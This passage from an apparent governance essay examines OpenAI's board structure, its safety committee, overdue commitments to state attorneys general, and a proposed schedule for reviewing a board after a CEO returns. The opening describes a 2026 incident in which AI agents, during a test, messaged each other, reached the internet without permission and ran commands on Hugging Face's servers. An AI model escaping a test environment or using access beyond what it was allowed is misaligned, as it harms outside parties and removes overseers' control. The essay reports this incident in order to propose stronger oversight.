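- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, according to the September review, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests within days.
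- By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the company handled and escalated early warnings badly. The leaders who dealt with the server failure in July did not realise that the agents had been using the server to communicate. The account does not mention the SSC. By mid-September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

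If the leaders responsible for the response did not understand what was happening, the SSC probably didn't either. If this inference is right, directors with no ties to Altman would have missed the danger too. Kolter has a right to the information that the commercial board receives, including anything extra about safety, but this right doesn't help him if management tells that board nothing.

The attack also exposed a problem with checking models mainly before release. The agents mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a committee that waited for release decisions might never have heard of the model. The SSC also has authority over development, so it could require the company to report any escape from a test environment within 24 hours, and forbid staff to restart the test until the committee's chair agrees.

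Such a rule still depends on employees who are willing to report problems. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

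The researchers are not neutral about their own dismissal, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for it. But the SSC should at least have heard those reasons before they lost their jobs. If managers don't have to tell the committee when they dismiss people who investigate a safety failure, other employees will be more careful about what they tell the committee.

### Two commitments that came due in October 2026

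The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, which gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline. He is an observer on the commercial board, not a director.

Whether Christiano satisfies the California agreement depends on the word "current". The agreement requires that within a year "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's announcement requires only that the board have two such directors, including the chair, and Christiano plainly qualifies under that version as announced.

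In a document from October 2025, "current" most naturally means someone who was already a director then. If so, one of those directors had to leave the commercial board, and Christiano doesn't count because he joined the Foundation eleven months later. OpenAI could reply that he was a current director at the deadline. The campaigners don't seem to have pressed the stricter reading. The September review paraphrased the term without the word "current", and the *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that Christiano's appointment met the term.

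The stricter reading would have made less difference than it seems. For example, if Seligman had given up her commercial seat and nobody had joined the Foundation, eight of the Foundation's ten directors would still have sat on both boards. With Christiano added, nine of eleven do, which is almost the same proportion. He also has not built up years of loyalty to the commercial board. I would treat the term as met in substance, with some doubt about the wording, and ask the California attorney general's office to publish its interpretation.

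OpenAI is more clearly overdue on its other commitment, the commercial company's yearly report on the mission. The company had not published its first report by early September, and none appears to have come out by early December. The plain meaning of "at least annually" is that the public should have had a report by the end of October, when a year had passed, even though the company might argue that the first report can cover all of 2026 because the agreement sets no publication date. The Foundation's tax filing is no substitute, because it covers the charity's finances in 2025, not the company's conduct.

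Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI could give the SSC a section in a similar report, listing the delays the committee requested, the incidents management reported to it and the number of people who work for it. The committee should write that section without needing management's approval.

### What a stock market listing could change

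AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 to become a public company. OpenAI's finance chief has since told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. A listing would make the board easier to check. American securities rules require a listed company to name the directors it considers independent, describe the kinds of relationships the board considered when judging independence, and disclose large deals with its own directors and executives. OpenAI would have to publish much of what the campaigners have requested.

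But the exchanges' rules on independent boards might not apply to OpenAI. The Foundation elects all the commercial directors, so OpenAI could probably use the controlled-company exemption that Anthropic uses. The agreements with the attorneys general would then be the main reason it still needed an independent majority and three independent committees.

New investors would also dilute the Foundation's stake. The September review estimated that a fundraising round in March 2026 might already have reduced it to about 22%. If it fell to 15%, the holders of 78% of the other shares could remove a director, down from 90% when the restructuring closed. Delaying a model would also be more costly, because the share price might fall within minutes of the announcement.

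The Foundation would also be under some of that pressure. It has a warrant that gives it the right to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the SSC favour speed. The effect may be small because the committee's members don't personally receive the shares, but they sit on the board of a charity whose plans depend on the company's growth.

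The most serious risk is that the Foundation gives up its control. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the special shares that let the Foundation appoint the company's directors. Investors who dislike charitable control might pay more for the company's stock if the Foundation gave up those special shares. The state would presumably receive 21 days' notice, since this would be a change of control, but nine of the eleven people making the decision also sit on the company board that would be freed from the Foundation's control.

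### A schedule for any board after a return

The OpenAI agreements mostly rely on the board to judge itself, and they set no date for anyone outside to check whether the safeguards still work. The following schedule is meant to help another company avoid both gaps. It is inferred from the cases and studies already described, because nobody has tested such a schedule as a whole.

| When | What should happen | Who is responsible |
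|---|---|---|
| Before the chief executive returns | The company signs an agreement that a named outsider can enforce in court | The old board |
| Within three months | Every director receives a fixed term, with the end dates staggered | Whoever appoints the directors |
| Within a year | Most members of any supervising body sit on no board that it supervises | The supervising body |
| Every year | A reviewer retests each director's ties, and the company publishes the decisions | A reviewer from outside the board |
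| Two years after the return | An outside firm reviews the whole board and publishes its own summary | A firm named in the agreement |
| Before a listing, a merger or a change in the dismissal rules | The reviewer repeats the retest, and the enforcer receives notice | The board |

Directors' ties to the company need retesting because they can change after a director joins the board. Bret Taylor's company Sierra launched publicly in February 2024, three months after he joined OpenAI's board, and has since become an OpenAI partner, so checking his ties only when he joined would not have been enough. The reviewer who repeats these checks might be a retired judge or a law firm that does no other work for the company, hired on a single three-year contract that management cannot end.

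Suppose the chief executive who dismissed Ruth Adler's rejection as unfair has returned, and a hospital executive with no ties to anyone at the company joins the new board. A year later, the AI company sells her hospital group a $30 million system at half price. The sale is below NYSE's 2% limit because the group has revenue of $2 billion, so she could pass the exchange's test again. The reviewer asks who approved the discount and learns that the chief executive did so himself, the week before the board discussed his bonus. The board should then remove her from the pay committee and find out whether she knew.

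After a chief executive returns, directors' terms should be staggered so that one person cannot replace the board all at once. With nine outside directors on single six-year terms, three seats would fall vacant every two years. Even a chief executive who started with no allies on the board and chose every new director would need four years to get a majority. To start the cycle, three directors would serve two years, three would serve four, and three would serve the full six. Those who joined through the return deal should get the shortest terms.

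If the chief executive's allies already hold six seats, staggered terms will make them just as slow to replace as independent directors, so a company should check directors' ties to the chief executive before it staggers their terms.

**Limits on overlapping boards.** Two of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors sit only on its board, and the other nine also sit on the commercial board. For directors who sit only on the Foundation's board to form a majority of six, four of those nine would need to give up one of their seats. The usual defence of overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know more about the business. A position like Kolter's could keep that benefit, since he can attend the commercial board's meetings and read its papers without being responsible for its profits. The chief executive should not sit on the supervising body.

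For each director, the company should publish the standard it used to judge independence, the ties it considered, their approximate size and why it found them acceptable. A statement such as "The board has determined that all outside directors are independent" gives readers none of this information. The company can disclose that a close friendship exists without revealing private details. Candidates who refuse even that much disclosure are probably better suited to being advisers than directors.

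The original agreement for the chief executive's return should set a date for an outside review, because a board that feels comfortable with its chief executive will find reasons to postpone one. Holding the review after two years gives the new directors time to face some difficult decisions while witnesses still remember the dismissal. The reviewers should ask whether the board has changed anything the chief executive cared about, whether the people who complained are still employed, and whether warnings reached the directors in time to act. They should also interview former employees.

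California can enforce its agreement with OpenAI by taking disputes to the state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The state is willing to sue the company, as it did in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. But attorneys general are elected officials with many other duties. California can also charge the Foundation for experts only when it reviews major transactions that require notice, so the state would have to pay for a general check on the directors' independence.

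A company with no charity in control has no attorney general overseeing it in this way. It could instead give the role of enforcer to a body like Anthropic's trust or to a large investor with no ties to the chief executive, and include the enforcer's right to sue in the contract. The company should also set aside money for the enforcer's lawyers before the chief executive returns. Otherwise the enforcer may have to ask the chief executive to pay for a lawsuit against the company.
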